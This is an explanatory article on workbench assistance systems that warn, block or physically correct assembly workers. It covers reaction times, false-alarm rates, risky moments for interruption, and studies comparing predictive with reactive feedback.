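# Interrupting or correcting a worker during an assembly task: safety, false alarms, trust and autonomy

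## What it means for a machine to interrupt assembly work

An assembly-assistance system is workbench equipment that monitors a person's work through cameras or other sensors and responds when the work goes wrong or seems about to. It might show a red light, speak a word, keep a screwdriver from starting or halt a robot arm. An *intervention* is any act by which the system interrupts, corrects, stops or redirects the person's work. A *cue* is an intervention that only informs, by light, sound, vibration, image or speech. A *physical intervention* stops, blocks or moves something.

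Suppose a worker is building a pneumatic cylinder, an air-driven piston used to open doors or close clamps. Its front and rear covers are about the same size, colour and shape. The front cover comes next, but the worker is reaching for the rear one, and in roughly a second it will be at the end of the tube. In that time, software using an overhead camera has to identify the cover, predict where the hand will take it, and warn the worker early enough to react. The worker may also know which cover it is and just be moving it out of the way.

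### Four kinds of system

A camera with a screen or projector is the least demanding setup for the worker, who doesn't have to wear a device. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, built for this same cylinder. Its software detects the parts and tools, tracks the worker's hands and checks which way up each cover is. If a step fails the check, the screen shows a reason, such as a wrong part or a wrong orientation, and the worker repeats or resets the step. If the software misses a step that the worker has finished, the worker can advance the program by hand, and the system logs this.

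In *TRAFA*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) tried to interrupt earlier. Their participants stacked coloured Duplo blocks in a set order while software forecast the path of their hands one second ahead. When the forecast path led to the stack and the last block touched was the wrong colour, the monitor flashed red, a loudspeaker played a warning tone and a voice named a colour.

A wearable device can cue a worker by laying instructions over their view of the parts, as an augmented-reality headset does, or by sound or vibration from an earphone or smartwatch. Rodriguez, Rodriguez and Barbalho (2026), in *A human-centered cognitive support framework for manual industrial assembly*, analysed 129 publications and found that augmented reality dominates research on supporting assembly workers. They also found studies in which it slowed people down on simple tasks, and they warn that it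 can reduce the wearer's awareness of nearby events, which matters a good deal if the device is supposed to make the bench safer.

Keeping a tool from running is a cruder way to interrupt. Many electric screwdrivers and nutrunners (powered wrenches that tighten to a set torque) work from a controller, which a plant can program to keep the motor off until a sensor confirms the right part or step. The worker may get no message and notice only that the trigger does nothing.

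The remaining kind is the *cobot*, a collaborative robot that shares its workspace with a person. It can halt, keep hold of a part instead of handing it over, or push back against the worker's hand to guide it. An automatic halt to protect a person is called a *protective stop*. A cobot can also undo the worker's mistake. In *Conceptualisation of a multimodal, non-intrusive, generative AI-based assistive system for assembly*, Simeone, Fan and colleagues (2025) programmed one to grip a part on a pump, pull it out and move it away. Their bench combined most of the devices above: two webcams, earphones, and a projector on the robot's arm that cast instructions onto the workpiece.

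### Five phases and a point of commitment

Standard times for hand movements help show how much a system can do in a second. Industrial engineers have timed these movements since the 1940s with Methods-Time Measurement (MTM), which divides manual work into basic motions and gives each a standard time. *Conjugated Capabilities* (2025) gives the elementary MTM cycle as reach, grip, transport, plug and let loose. Here the cycle ends with fastening instead, because fixing a part in place usually matters more for interruption than letting go of it. The times below come from the MTM Association's *MTM-1 Data Card* (2019) and are for a light part and distances of 30 cm.

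| Phase | Example | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | to a single part | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grasp | a part lying by itself | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Carry | to an exact location | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Place | a symmetrical part: loose, close or tight fit | 0.20, 0.58 or 1.55 | 1.28, 1.66 or 2.62 |
| Fasten | one firm push, as on a snap fit | 0.38 | varies |

Picking a small part out of a jumbled bin adds about 0.3 seconds. These times are for practised workers, and for them they are fairly accurate. In *Models Matter* (2026), certified skilled workers took between 8% less and 4% more time than MTM predicted. A novice will usually be slower, which gives a system more time to interrupt.

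A worker takes a fraction of a second to react to an interruption. In *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* (Hannah, Muralidharan and Aron, 2022), volunteers moved a computer mouse to a target and had to stop on a signal, which came in a quarter of the trials. The movement broke off about 0.33 seconds after the signal, whether the signal came early or late, and people could stop almost up to the target. People begin to change direction sooner. In *Investigating the Speed and Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections* (2025), the hand began to correct about 0.21 seconds after a visible change of target and about 0.13 seconds after one that the person could feel.

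A person can still stop a hand movement partway through. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016) describes work that put a "point of no return" about 0.2 seconds before a self-initiated movement begins, but that is the last moment at which a person can avoid moving at all.

For the cylinder, if the software can identify the cover only once the hand has closed on it, little time is left to stop the worker. The carry lasts 0.54 seconds and stopping takes 0.33, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the camera, the software and the cue. That is three frames at the 15 frames a second of the block-stacking system of Mokhtar and colleagues. The 0.33 seconds is probably optimistic, since the volunteers at the mouse were waiting for a signal and a worker is not. Mokhtar's group forecast the movement instead of waiting to observe it because the available time is so short. A close fit also helps,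 because the worker spends another half second lining the part up. The general-purpose AI model that Simeone and colleagues used to compare photographs averaged 5.9 seconds per check, which is fast enough to inspect a finished step but too slow to stop a hand during the carry.

The deadline for an interruption is the *point of commitment*, after which the worker can no longer change an action without undoing it. Its place depends on the product. With a glued part, the worker is committed on contact, and with a snap fit, after a push of 0.38 seconds. Setting the cylinder cover on the tube commits the worker only weakly, since lifting it off again takes almost no effort. The commitment is much stronger once the tie rods that hold the cylinder together are tight. Somebody has to mark the point for each step and assess how much effort undoing the action would take before and after it.

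People handle parts in order to think, so a system that treats every approach to a wrong part as a mistake will interrupt their thinking. The block-stacking study counted an error only when someone placed a wrong block on the stack, not when they touched, gripped or moved it. *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, went further. It used tangrams, puzzles in which seven flat pieces make up a figure and the player may place them in any order. A placement counted as a mistake only if it put a piece into a section of the figure that already had all its pieces of that type. Turning a piece around inside its proper section did not count.

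### The scale from silence to steering

Silence is the lowest level on the scale, and it is also a design choice. The next level is information, such as the next step on a screen or a green light to go on. A warning tells the worker that the present action is wrong or is about to be. It may come before the mistake is complete (*predictive feedback*) or after it (*reactive feedback*). A signal can also fall between information and warning. In one version of the tangram system, a tone grew louder as the software's estimated probability of a wrong placement rose, with no single moment of alarm.

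The next form of interruption is withholding progress, as when Delphin's program stays on a step until the worker repeats it. This blocks the procedure but leaves the worker's hands free. The program compares the path of the worker's hand with an expert's recorded path and fails the step if the two differ too much. A worker who fits the right cover correctly, but by an unusual route, may therefore have to do it again.

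Locked tools and protective stops belong to the stopping level. The highest level is steering, in which a force moves the worker's hand or a robot takes the part away.

The system's errors disrupt the worker more at each step up the scale. A mistaken light draws a glance, a mistaken lock delays the worker until the tool is released, and a mistaken push moves the hand of someone who was right. The *override*, the worker's means of refusing, silencing or cancelling an intervention, therefore matters more towards the top of the scale.

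A system can start at the low end of the scale and move up only when a level fails. In the pump study by Simeone and colleagues, the system warned the worker before each step known to cause trouble, gave a corrective instruction if an error followed, and used the cobot if the worker's own correction was not enough. Three workers each did four such steps. No further help was needed after the warning in eleven of the twelve cases, and the cobot stepped in for the other. The study had no comparison without warnings, so it is unknown how many of the eleven would have gone right anyway.

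### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whenever a system could raise an alarm, there are four possible outcomes. If something is wrong, an alarm is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. If nothing is wrong, an alarm is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct silence*.

In their tangram study, Mokhtar and colleagues ran their software over recordings of 498 placements, 96 of them wrong, and counted a warning as a hit only if it came at least 0.44 seconds before the piece landed. They published the totals and two rates. If each false alarm belongs to one correct placement, we can use these to calculate the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct placements without a warning, to within a placement or two.

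| | Wrong placement | Correct placement |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 74 hits | 90 false alarms |
| **Silence** | 22 misses | 312 correct silences |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 74 out of 164 (45%). *Recall* is the share of mistakes that trigger an alarm, here 74 out of 96 (77%). The *base rate* is how often the mistake occurs, regardless of alarms, here 96 out of 498 (19%).

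Buyers of such a system should ask what a quoted false-alarm percentage is a percentage of. The 90 false alarms are 18% of all placements, 22% of the correct placements and 55% of the alarms, and a seller is likely to quote the smallest figure. Simeone's group report 16% false positives and no misses for their pump. The 16% appears to be a share of all checks, so it is comparable to the 18%, not the 55%.

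Precision also falls as errors become rarer, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a practised worker misplaces one part in a hundred, and the tangram software keeps its 77% recall and still raises an alarm on 22% of correct placements. Over 10,000 placements, it would produce 77 hits and about 2,200 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in thirty would be correct.

Base rates for errors on production lines are hard to find. In *IMPACT*, Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026) recorded 13 people assembling and dismantling an angle grinder in a laboratory. They labelled 14% of the annotated segments as anomalies and another 2% as recovery from an anomaly. But nine of the 13 were novices, and the anomaly label covers errors of timing, position, handling and procedure as well as wrong parts and wrong tools. The rate should be lower, perhaps far lower, in a factory with trained staff.

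Precision depends on the task as much as on the base rate. In the block-stacking study, where the order was fixed, the software forecast the next block with 99% precision. When the same group adapted that system to the tangrams, where people chose their own order, its precision in identifying mistakes was 25%. The two tests measured somewhat different things, but the gap is large enough that a precision figure from one task is nearly useless for predicting precision on another.

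### Quality errors and dangers to the person

Fitting a rear cover in place of a front cover is a *quality error*, which leads to rework, a scrapped product or a complaint. A hand between a moving robot arm and the bench is a *danger to the person*, and it may arise even when the worker is doing everything correctly.

Quality errors and dangers give the system different deadlines. It can flag a quality error until the point of commitment, and often later if the step is easy to undo. It must respond to a danger before contact, which can come in the middle of a reach. The acceptable number of false alarms also differs. A plant can reasonably accept many needless robot stops to avoid one crushed finger, but a warning light that is wrong half the time may be worse than no light if the part lifts straight off again. Physical intervention is easiest to justify when it halts the machine that creates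 the danger, and much harder to justify when it pushes a worker's hand away from the wrong cover.

The systems of Delphin, Simeone and Mokhtar all look for quality errors, and nobody should rely on any of them to protect a person. Cobots have separate safety functions for that. The tangram software missed 22 of 96 mistakes, which is tolerable in a puzzle but far too many for a safety system.

Some assembly errors affect both quality and safety. A badly fitted guard on an angle grinder is a quality error at the bench and a danger to whoever later uses the grinder. That danger is a strong reason to keep the grinder from leaving the bench, but it doesn't justify startling the worker, who is in no danger and has time to refit the guard.

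### How common these systems are

Nobody seems to publish a count of assembly benches with systems that intervene. Many benches could have them, since Rodriguez and colleagues cite estimates that 43% of assembly systems are still mainly manual, 34% combine people and machines, and 23% are highly automated. Of the four kinds of system, only cobots have a public sales figure. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*, a trade-press report of data from the International Federation of Robotics, puts 2024 sales at more than 64,500, nearly 12% of new industrial robots, but that includes cobots for every purpose and in every kind of plant. EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* (2025) summarises a European survey of more than 41,000 workplaces, including offices, which found that 43% cover digital technologies of any kind in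 their risk assessments. Rodriguez's group found that users value some projectors for training and for introducing new products, but do not yet regard them as mature enough for series production. The camera systems described above are laboratory prototypes. Delphin's group tested theirs on eight people, Simeone's on three, and Mokhtar's on twenty in each study. Tools that lock are probably the most widespread of the four, because the controller is often there already, but that is a guess.

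## Finding the moments when an interruption is dangerous

An interruption can injure a worker, for example by making them flinch while holding a heavy part or look away from a turning drill. It can also make them lose their place in the job, which is less visible. On returning to the task, they may skip or repeat a step, or hurry to make up the time. Timing matters a great deal for both risks. A tone that is harmless while the worker's hands are empty could cause an accident two seconds later, when they are lifting a heavy part.

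### Harm to the body

Interruption researchers have mostly measured time, errors and mood, often with people sitting at computers. The experiments described below were not about injuries or dropped parts, so the four hazards here are based on reasoning about hands and machines, which a plant can check against its own accident and near-miss records.

An interruption can be dangerous because it startles the worker. A sudden loud sound makes people blink, hunch and bend their arms involuntarily. This is harmless when their hands are empty, but it may do serious harm when they are holding a blade or a soldering iron, and a finger resting on a trigger may squeeze it. Loudness and suddenness cause the flinch, so a correct warning startles people as easily as a false one.

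A glance at a monitor is slower but just as awkward. Suppose an electric screwdriver turns at 600 revolutions a minute and drives a screw that advances 0.7 mm per turn. If the worker looks away for one second, the screw travels 7 mm. In that time a short screw can go all the way in crooked, or the bit can slip off the head towards the worker's other hand.

For someone holding a load, a stop can be worse than a warning. If a hoist or cobot carrying part of the weight halts, the worker has to keep holding the rest, perhaps with outstretched arms. A screen that stays on a failed step, as in Delphin and colleagues' system, can cause a milder version of this problem, because a worker with both hands under a heavy casting can't easily repeat or reset anything.

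Stopping a worker's hand may be the wrong thing to do when it is near a moving part. At the standard MTM pace for a 30 cm reach, the hand averages about 65 cm a second. It would travel roughly another 20 cm in the 0.33 seconds that Hannah's volunteers needed to stop. A shout of "stop" as the hand nears the path of a robot arm could therefore leave the hand at rest in that path. The warning has to come before the hand gets close; otherwise, the system should stop the machine and not interrupt the worker.

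### Losing one's place

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) measured how easily people lose their place in a fixed sequence. In the study, 300 students repeated a cycle of seven short judgements about characters on a screen, in the order spelled by the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, they judged whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. A step took a little under three seconds, and nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, a box replaced the task, and the student had to type a short code before going on.

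| Interruption | Wrong step straight after it | Wrong step later on |
|---|---|---|
| Four characters, 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Two letters, 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The interruptions caused extra errors only on the first step afterward, and only in the choice of step. Students who picked the right step judged the characters as accurately as before. They resumed about 0.3 seconds more slowly after the longer interruption and no more slowly after the shorter one. A plant that measured only the delay after each alarm would wrongly conclude that a three-second alarm is harmless.

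According to Altmann's group, attending to one step makes the next easier to recall, and the errors occur because an interruption cuts this process off. Forgetting over time can't be the whole explanation, because the two-letter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step.

After an interruption, the students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. The difference was clear with the four-character code but too small to be sure of with the two-letter one. In uninterrupted work, they skipped more steps than they repeated. At a bench, the steps that need the most protection are those where a mistake is hard to see. A worker will usually notice a second washer on a bolt. A second shot of glue is harder to notice, and so is a skipped final tightening, because a loose screw looks much like a tight one.

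Interruptions are also risky just before the small steps that remain once the main goal is complete. Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies found higher error rates on such steps. At a workbench, these include pulling out a locating pin once the part is fastened, or taking the key out of a drill chuck. An interruption between the last screw and the pin is badly timed, even though the worker seems to have finished.

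These error rates allow a rough check on whether a warning system does more good than harm. In the earlier illustration of a practised worker who misplaces one part in a hundred, the tangram software of Mokhtar's group would interrupt about 2,200 correct placements to catch 77 wrong ones. If each false alarm caused as many errors as the 4.4-second interruption did among the students, the worker would go to the wrong step about 88 more times, more than the number of mistakes the system caught. With the figures for the shorter interruption, it would be about 50 more times. The true number is probably lower, because a red flash is less demanding than typing a code and a half-built product shows where the worker was. But it may not be zero, so trials of such a system should count the errors in the step after each alarm.

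### The time needed to resume

The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the main task. In that time the person has to remember what they were doing and find their place. People often lose more time than this, because they may work slowly for a while after that first action.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effects of interruption in office-like work. Fifty people did computer tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding numbers, counting words or reading a passage. A second task, either a news item or a decision about shares, appeared in the middle of a task for half the people and between tasks for the others. Everyone had the same amount of work, so any difference came from the timing.

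People interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer, depending on the task. The average delay was 3 to 4.5 seconds on a 29-second task, not counting the interruption itself. When the same interrupting task came between tasks, there was no significant slowdown. Mid-task interruptions were also 31% to 106% more annoying, and people's anxiety rose about twice as much over the session.

The errors are harder to interpret, because people interrupted mid-task made about twice as many (0.22 per task against 0.11), but the extra errors also appeared on their uninterrupted tasks. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption reserve some attention for it. If so, a system that frequently interrupts people makes their work worse even when it isn't interrupting them.

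A recent experiment supports this, at least for speed. Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, had people memorise a five-step sequence and interrupted them in either a quarter or three-quarters of their runs through it, once or three times per interrupted run. Those interrupted in three-quarters of their runs got back to the sequence faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest interruptions, so people seem to get better at handling interruptions. But the group with the most interruptions was slower than all the others when they weren't interrupted.

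In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey studied how to choose better moments to interrupt. They showed 25 people videos of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one action ended and the next began. The "best" moments were the boundaries that most people marked, and the "worst" were points in the middle of an action with little agreement. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised film clips and searched the web while a full-screen news item appeared at the best moment, the worst moment, a random moment or not at all.

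The paper's results show that annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, although its introduction describes this as a 56% reduction from worst to best, which would be a bigger difference. Time pressure was 55% higher at the worst moments, and people rated the software as more respectful of their work when it chose a good moment. Task time and resumption lag did not differ significantly, but the software logged events only to the nearest second and would have missed small differences. The study is therefore good evidence that timing changes how people feel about a system, and weaker evidence that it changes how they perform.

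Time pressure matters at a bench because it makes workers hurry. Bailey and Konstan saw a hint of this when people did a second task about 15% faster if it interrupted them mid-task. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and the researchers think people were trying to get back to their work. On a production line, the next unit arrives on schedule even if the worker has lost ten seconds. A worker trying to make up that time will probably rush the steps that nobody checks.

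### From the desk to the bench

Unlike in these tasks, the partly built product in assembly helps by showing workers where they stopped. *Coordinating the interruption of assembly workers in manufacturing* (Kolbeinsson, Thorvald and Lindblom, 2017) tested interruptions on a simulated production line. Participants fitted the two front wheels to pedal cars, choosing wheels of the right hardness, threading on a washer and bolt and tightening with a cordless drill. Recorded factory noise played and a new car was always waiting. Occasionally a phone in the worker's pocket sounded and vibrated, and the worker had to walk about four metres to a terminal, decode a message and answer it.

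The researchers sent the message at once, at a point they had picked as convenient, or on a fixed schedule, or they let the worker choose when to answer. All four methods slowed assembly, and none slowed it significantly more than another. However, *Assessing the Learning Curve of Human Operators Under Verbal Distraction* (2025) still summarises the literature as finding that immediate interruptions cause the most errors and delays. Kolbeinsson and colleagues trace this common view to a computer game in which the interrupting task covered the screen. A partly built pedal car stays in view, so the worker can see what to do next.

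Assembly errors did not rise significantly either, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only 24 people's results counted, errors were rare, and the researchers calculated a statistical power of about 0.59. The average number of errors was lowest when nobody interrupted.

In one study, people told to respond immediately still finished the operation in hand before they answered the phone. They were choosing a safe moment themselves, which a cue allows but a locked tool or a halted robot doesn't. The same habit means an ordinary message tone won't stop a worker who is about to fit the wrong part, because the worker will fit it before looking.

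Of the messages sent at "convenient" moments, those between one car and the next got through, but many people missed those between the first wheel and the second. Kolbeinsson's group suggest that workers were already thinking about the second wheel before they started on it. Workers may therefore not experience a break between steps where the instruction sheet shows one.

Pankok, Zahabi and colleagues (2017) also studied handwork in *The effects of interruption similarity and complexity on performance*. Eighteen students built a 36-layer Lego model, and at a random point a bell sent them to another table to do either sums or a second Lego build. They took longer to get back to work after the second build than after the sums. This matters for systems that correct workers by showing them assembly steps. A picture of the current step is probably harmless, but sending the worker back to redo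 an earlier, similar-looking step may well make them lose their place.

Mental disruption can affect manual work too. Pankok's group cite a study of nurses giving medicines, in which error rates and severity rose by 12–13% with more interruptions, although busy wards might cause both the interruptions and the errors. *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (Billing, Fraboni and colleagues, 2025) summarises a cobot study in which older workers made more errors and took longer when they did mental arithmetic during a shared assembly task, yet rated their own performance no worse. Workers may therefore not know whether an alarm puts them off, though asking them is still worthwhile.

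The results from desk work on annoyance and on waiting for a break between tasks probably carry over to assembly fairly well. The error rates carry over best when the worker can't tell by looking at the product whether a step was done, as with torque, glue or grease. In nearly all these experiments the interruption was a separate job, whereas a correction is about the work in hand and may last only a second. Corrections should therefore be less disruptive, but a designer who relies on this should measure it.

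### Going through the task phase by phase

To list the good and bad moments for interrupting work at a particular bench, a designer first divides the job into phases. *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) used hierarchical task analysis for a similar purpose, breaking a task into smaller and smaller parts to find where one event ends and another begins. At a bench, a new phase should begin whenever a hand picks up or lets go of something, or a machine starts or stops. Work instructions are usually too coarse for this, since a single step such as "fit housing" may contain four phases with quite different risks. An easy way to check the phases is to film several workers and ask them to mark the breaks, as Adamczyk and Bailey did.

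For each phase, the designer notes what the hands are holding, what is moving, where the eyes need to be and what the product looks like if the work stops halfway. Then comes the question of what a sound, a light or a stop would do at that moment, and the designer gives the phase one of three marks:

- "Intervene now" means that the worker can react safely and that reacting still helps.
- "Hold until a safe moment" means that an interruption would probably cause a mistake or spoil the part, so a message about quality has to wait.
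- "Only to prevent injury" means that the interruption could itself hurt someone, so nothing less than a danger to a person justifies it.

The table applies this to four common operations. The entries are judgements for an imagined bench, not test results, and a real bench may differ.

| Phase | A sound | A light | A stop | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Housing:** hands empty | Safe | Safe | Nothing to stop | Intervene now |
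| **Housing:** lifting and carrying | May loosen the grip | Takes eyes off the path | Leaves the worker holding the weight | Only to prevent injury |
| **Housing:** lowering onto the fixture | May jerk the fingers under the edge | Takes eyes off the fingers | May leave fingers under the load | Only to prevent injury |
| **Housing:** resting, not yet clamped | Safe | Safe | Keeps the clamp open | Intervene now |
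| **Screw:** bit in place, tool off | Safe | Safe | Trigger does nothing | Intervene now |
| **Screw:** running down | May twitch the trigger hand | Takes eyes off the bit | May jerk the wrist | Hold until a safe moment |
| **Screw:** final tightening | May make the worker let go early | Takes eyes off the bit | Leaves a loose screw that looks tight | Hold until a safe moment |
| **Press fit:** loading the part, ram up | May startle a hand under the ram | Safe if the ram can't move | Keeps the ram from starting | Intervene now, by locking the ram |
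| **Press fit:** ram descending, no contact | May bring a hand back in | May bring a hand back in | Saves both parts | Intervene now, by stopping the ram |
| **Press fit:** part entering the bore | May bring a hand back in | May bring a hand back in | Leaves the part stuck halfway | Only to prevent injury |
| **Next part:** reaching, nothing moving | Safe | Safe | Nothing to stop | Intervene now |
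| **Next part:** reaching past a moving cobot | May freeze the hand in the way | Takes eyes off the robot | Halting the robot removes the danger | Only to prevent injury |

If the camera recognises a wrong housing only after the worker has picked it up, the system should wait until the housing is on the fixture before alerting the worker. A few seconds' delay does little harm to quality, because an unclamped housing can be lifted off again, but the worker has to do a second heavy lift. It is better to identify the housing on the pallet, while the worker's hands are still empty. Many difficult phases can be handled in the same way, by moving the check to an earlier phase.

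When the worker is already driving a screw, the system can also wait for a safe moment to interrupt, which comes within a second or two, when the worker releases the trigger. This wait does no harm with an ordinary machine screw. But if the screw cuts its own thread or carries thread-locking glue, the worker passes the point of commitment during the wait, so the system has to find the error before the tool starts.

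The content of a message can make it dangerous, as well as its timing. At the press, "Bearing crooked" tempts the worker to reach in and straighten the bearing. The system should therefore stop the ram first and give the message only when the ram is locked and the worker can safely reach in. This does not replace the guards or controls that normally keep hands out of a press. Once the bearing has started into the bore, stopping the ram won't save the part, and the worker can reject it after the ram has gone back up.

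The system has the least information when a worker is reaching for the next part, and the worker may only want to move the part aside. This complicates interrupting during the reach, which otherwise seems ideal because the hand is empty and nothing needs undoing. If a cobot is moving nearby, the intervention should act on the robot. How quickly the robot can stop is a separate calculation.

The system needs a rule for when to release a held message, such as "tool off and hand away from the part". It also needs a rule for cancelling the message if the worker has already corrected the mistake. Some people missed the phone between wheels, which is a reason to keep a held cue on until the worker acknowledges it. After an interruption, the system can help the worker resume by showing the last completed step and the next one, and by checking the first step after the interruption more strictly than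 the rest.

The difference between the "hold" and "only to prevent injury" marks matters most when the system can't reliably identify the worker's phase. Misjudging a "hold" phase usually results in a spoiled screw, but misjudging an "only to prevent injury" phase may make someone drop a housing. When the software can't tell which phase the worker is in, it should therefore withhold its quality messages while the separate safety functions keep working as usual.

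## Warning before a mistake is made or after it

A designer who knows which moments are safe for an interruption still has to decide what should trigger a warning. Suppose the worker assembling the pneumatic cylinder is about to fit the rear cover where the front one belongs. A predictive cue would sound while the worker is moving the cover toward the tube, and a reactive cue would sound once the cover is in place. A held message would wait for a natural pause, perhaps until the worker has let go of the cover and turned to the tie rods.

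Reactive feedback, given after a mistake, is the easiest kind to build. The camera checks a cover that is already on a tube, so the system doesn't have to predict what the worker will do with it, and the check can take several seconds. The drawback is that the worker has to undo the mistake. This takes only a moment if the cover is loose, but if it is glued, the whole part is lost.

Predictive feedback can stop a worker before they glue a part incorrectly. But the system has to predict the mistake, so it will sometimes warn people who were about to do the right thing. The warning also comes in the middle of a movement, when it may startle workers or make them lose their place.

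Waiting for a pause avoids interrupting the worker mid-task, although the pedal-car experiment by Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggests that the benefit may be modest at a bench. In the meantime, the worker may build on top of the mistake, for example by tightening the tie rods over the wrong cover.

### How human instructors time a correction

People who guide others by voice also have to choose whether to speak before or after a mistake. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 115 recorded sessions in which an instructor watched someone through a camera and talked them through a task, such as making coffee. For each unprompted remark, the researchers marked the first sign that help might be necessary (F), the moment when there was enough evidence to be sure (E) and the last moment at which the remark would still have been useful (L). Language models marked these points first, and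 the researchers then checked all of one set of recordings and about a tenth of the other.

Three researchers also rated how appropriate 79 of the instructors' remarks would have been at six different times each. The group fitted a scoring rule to these ratings. For an unprompted remark made at time t, the score is:

- between F and E: 1 − 0.7 × ((E − t) / (E − F))²
- between E and L: √cos(90° × (t − E) / (L − E))
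- at any other time: zero

A remark at the first sign therefore scores 0.3, and one at E scores 1. Halfway from E to L the score is still 0.84, but nine-tenths of the way there it is down to 0.40. A short delay after E lowers the score much less than speaking at the first sign does. The exact curve won't transfer to assembly, because these remarks had seconds to spare, whereas a hand carrying a cover may pass F, E and L in about one second. The general advice to warn when the evidence is sufficient, rather than at earlier hints, probably does transfer.

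In one set of recordings, where users had read the recipe beforehand and could mostly manage alone, instructors made no comment on 69.6% of completed steps. In the other set, where users depended on the instructor for each step, the figure was only 21.9%. A system that announces the next step after every step would suit a trainee but irritate an experienced worker. The recordings don't show how much silence is best, because speaking might also have been appropriate when an instructor said nothing.

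Software is much worse at this. Zhao's group tested AI models that watch live video and speak, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, and scored them on the necessary unprompted remarks. No model reached 0.07, while the instructors scored above 0.88. The instructors had an advantage, since their own remarks had defined the useful periods. But when the researchers gave Gemini the right moment to speak, its score rose only from 0.06 to 0.26, so timing wasn't its only problem. In *GuideMe* (2026), another test on streaming video, some models spoke almost constantly and others hardly ever.

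Mokhtar's group in Bonn avoided the general problem by choosing tasks in which a mistake has an exact definition and training small networks only for those tasks.

### Block stacking: forecasting where the hand will go

TRAFA, the block-stacking system, takes its name from its three stages: track, forecast and act.

For tracking, one program finds the blocks in the overhead camera's image and a small neural network classifies their colours. A separate network analyses only the top of the stack, which the participant's hands often hide. A hand tracker follows 42 points on the two hands, and when the fingertips overlap a block in the image, the software records that block as the last one touched.

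The forecasting network takes the hand positions from the last 15 frames and predicts them for the next 15 frames, about one second. It also receives the positions of the blocks, because a hand in this task is usually heading for a block or the stack. Mokhtar and colleagues trained it to predict the fingertips most accurately.

The warning goes off only if the predicted path enters a small rectangle around the base plate. It does not go off if the blue block is next and the participant slides the yellow block to the edge of the table.

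### How much time a one-second forecast gives

Mokhtar's group chose one second because it is long enough for a person to notice a warning and act on it, and short enough for the forecast to stay fairly reliable. The sum looks comfortable:

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.00 |
| Processing one frame | −0.07 |
| Human response | −0.20 to −0.30 |
| Left for changing course | 0.63 to 0.73 |

The hand may change direction just after the camera has taken a frame, which can shorten this margin by almost another 0.07 seconds.

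The rule also depends on the last block touched, so a useful warning can't come before the participant touches the wrong block. At the standard MTM pace, a practised worker grasps a part, carries it 30 cm and places it loosely in 0.81 seconds. Subtracting the processing and response times leaves 0.44 to 0.54 seconds. The participants were much slower, taking 33.1 seconds for seven blocks even without feedback. That is nearly five seconds per block, though some of it was thinking time.

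The response time of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds is reasonably well supported. In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* (Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah, 2025), 20 people reached towards a target with the whole arm and had to stop on a signal. Two methods of measurement put the stopping time at 0.26 and 0.27 seconds. But the second method timed when the hand stopped speeding up, and momentum kept the arm moving a little longer. Like Hannah's earlier volunteers, these people were expecting a stop signal, yet they still reached the target in 2.8% of the trials that had one.

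The length of the message also matters. If TRAFA's warning tone lasted 0.25 seconds and the spoken colour 0.5 seconds (invented figures), the word would finish 0.75 seconds after the alarm began, when a practised worker would have nearly placed the block. The tone therefore has to stop the worker, because the colour comes too late to help with anything except what to do next. In the trial of *Pro²Assist* (2026), an assistant on augmented-reality glasses, some of the 20 users thought the timing was right but wanted shorter messages, and most of these users had done the task before.

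### What the block-stacking trial found

Twenty people from a university campus did 14 trials each, two in each of seven conditions, in random order. At the start of each trial, the monitor showed the names of seven colours for one second. The participant then had to stack seven blocks in that order from memory.

In the table, a "perfect trial" is one in which the participant never put a wrong block on the stack. "Sequence errors" is the smallest number of additions, removals and swaps needed to turn the participant's sequence into the right one.

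| Feedback | Perfect trials | Sequence errors | Cues per trial | Correct blocks per minute | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 2.70 | – | 7.3 | 33.1 |
| Reactive, sound | 17.5% | 1.98 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 46.0 |
| Reactive, picture | 10.0% | 2.30 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 49.3 |
| Reactive, both | 17.5% | 1.90 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 46.1 |
| **Reactive, average** | **15.0%** | **2.06** | **2.3** | **7.7** | **47.1** |
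| Predictive, sound | 70.0% | 0.75 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 44.4 |
| Predictive, picture | 60.0% | 0.93 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 49.7 |
| Predictive, both | 65.0% | 0.53 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 46.7 |
| **Predictive, average** | **65.0%** | **0.74** | **2.5** | **8.7** | **46.9** |

Predictive feedback led to clearly more perfect trials and fewer sequence errors than reactive feedback, and to a smaller but still significant increase in correct blocks per minute. Of the 20 people, 19 had more perfect trials with predictive feedback and all 20 had fewer sequence errors. The number of cues was about the same in both conditions, so the benefit came from giving them earlier.

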